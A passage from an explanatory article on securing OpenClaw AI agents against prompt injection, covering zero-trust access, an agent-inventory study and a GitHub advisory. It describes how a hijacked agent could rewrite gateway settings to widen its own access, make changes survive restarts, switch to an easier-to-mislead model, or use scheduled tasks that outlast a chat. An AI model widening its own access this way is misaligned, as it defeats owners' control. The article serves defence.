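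Official guidance supports these limits in general terms. OpenAI advises companies that deploy agents that permission controls must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. It refers to *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), published in 2020 by the US standards institute NIST, which tells organisations to grant access one session at a time, with only the privileges a task needs, and not to trust a request just because it comes from inside their network. This reduces what a hijacked agent can reach, but it doesn't detect the hijacking, because the agent presents a genuine credential.

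NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and the center has summarised the responses it received on agent security.

Owners and companies also need to know what access they have given their agents. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a standard inventory of an agent's tools, credentials, memory and approval rules, which software can compare between versions. In their test, the software correctly identified all 33 changes they had made to the inventories of 13 open-source agents, such as an added tool or a missing approval step. This was a fairly easy test because the changes were already in the inventories. The software wouldn't find a tool that an agent installed itself and nobody recorded.

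### Stopping an agent from widening its own access

Any limit in the gateway's settings is weak if the agent can change those settings. OpenClaw has a tool, also called "gateway", that lets the agent change them for the command owner. Until April 2026, OpenClaw protected the most sensitive settings with a list of those the agent was not allowed to change. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the developers maintained this list by hand and didn't keep it up to date as they added new settings.

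Before version 2026.4.23, a hijacked agent could change how OpenClaw ran commands, where it forwarded credentials or which network connections it trusted, and the changes could survive a restart. Now the agent can change only a short list of permitted settings, and OpenClaw rejects all other changes. If the developers forget to classify a new setting, the agent can't change it. The owner has to make more changes by hand, but this is a minor inconvenience because most people rarely change these settings.

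The permitted list still includes some settings for prompts, model choice and mention gating, which makes the agent reply only when it is mentioned. A hijacked agent might change these to answer every message in a group or to switch to a model that is easier to mislead. The list also applies only to this one tool. An agent that can run any command on the gateway's computer may be able to edit the configuration file directly, so the protection works best alongside a sandbox.

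Another tool, "cron", creates scheduled tasks that keep running after a chat ends. OpenClaw blocks both tools for everyone except the owner, and its guide recommends removing them from any agent that handles untrusted content.

### What OpenClaw counts as a vulnerability

The GitHub Advisory Database rates the configuration flaw as high severity, although only the owner's agent could use the tool. It does so because OpenClaw doesn't treat the model as trustworthy and the list was an explicit boundary between the model and the owner. This fits the developers' rule that a prompt injection is a vulnerability only if it gets past such a boundary.

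HiddenLayer's attack would probably not have counted as a vulnerability under the OpenClaw developers' rule, because the default settings let the agent run commands without asking. If OpenClaw adopted the researchers' proposal to require approval before an agent changes its own standing instructions, a web page that got around the approval would count. The researchers and developers therefore disagree mainly about which boundaries should exist by default.

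The developers have a reasonable case for letting owners choose, since many people install OpenClaw because it acts without constant questions. But the critics are right that even if an owner trusts only themselves, their agent still reads other people's text. That owner can start from the stricter configuration in OpenClaw's guide, which blocks shell commands, file tools and scheduled tasks, and then add back what they need. Until they restore file access, the agent can't look up anything in their notes files.
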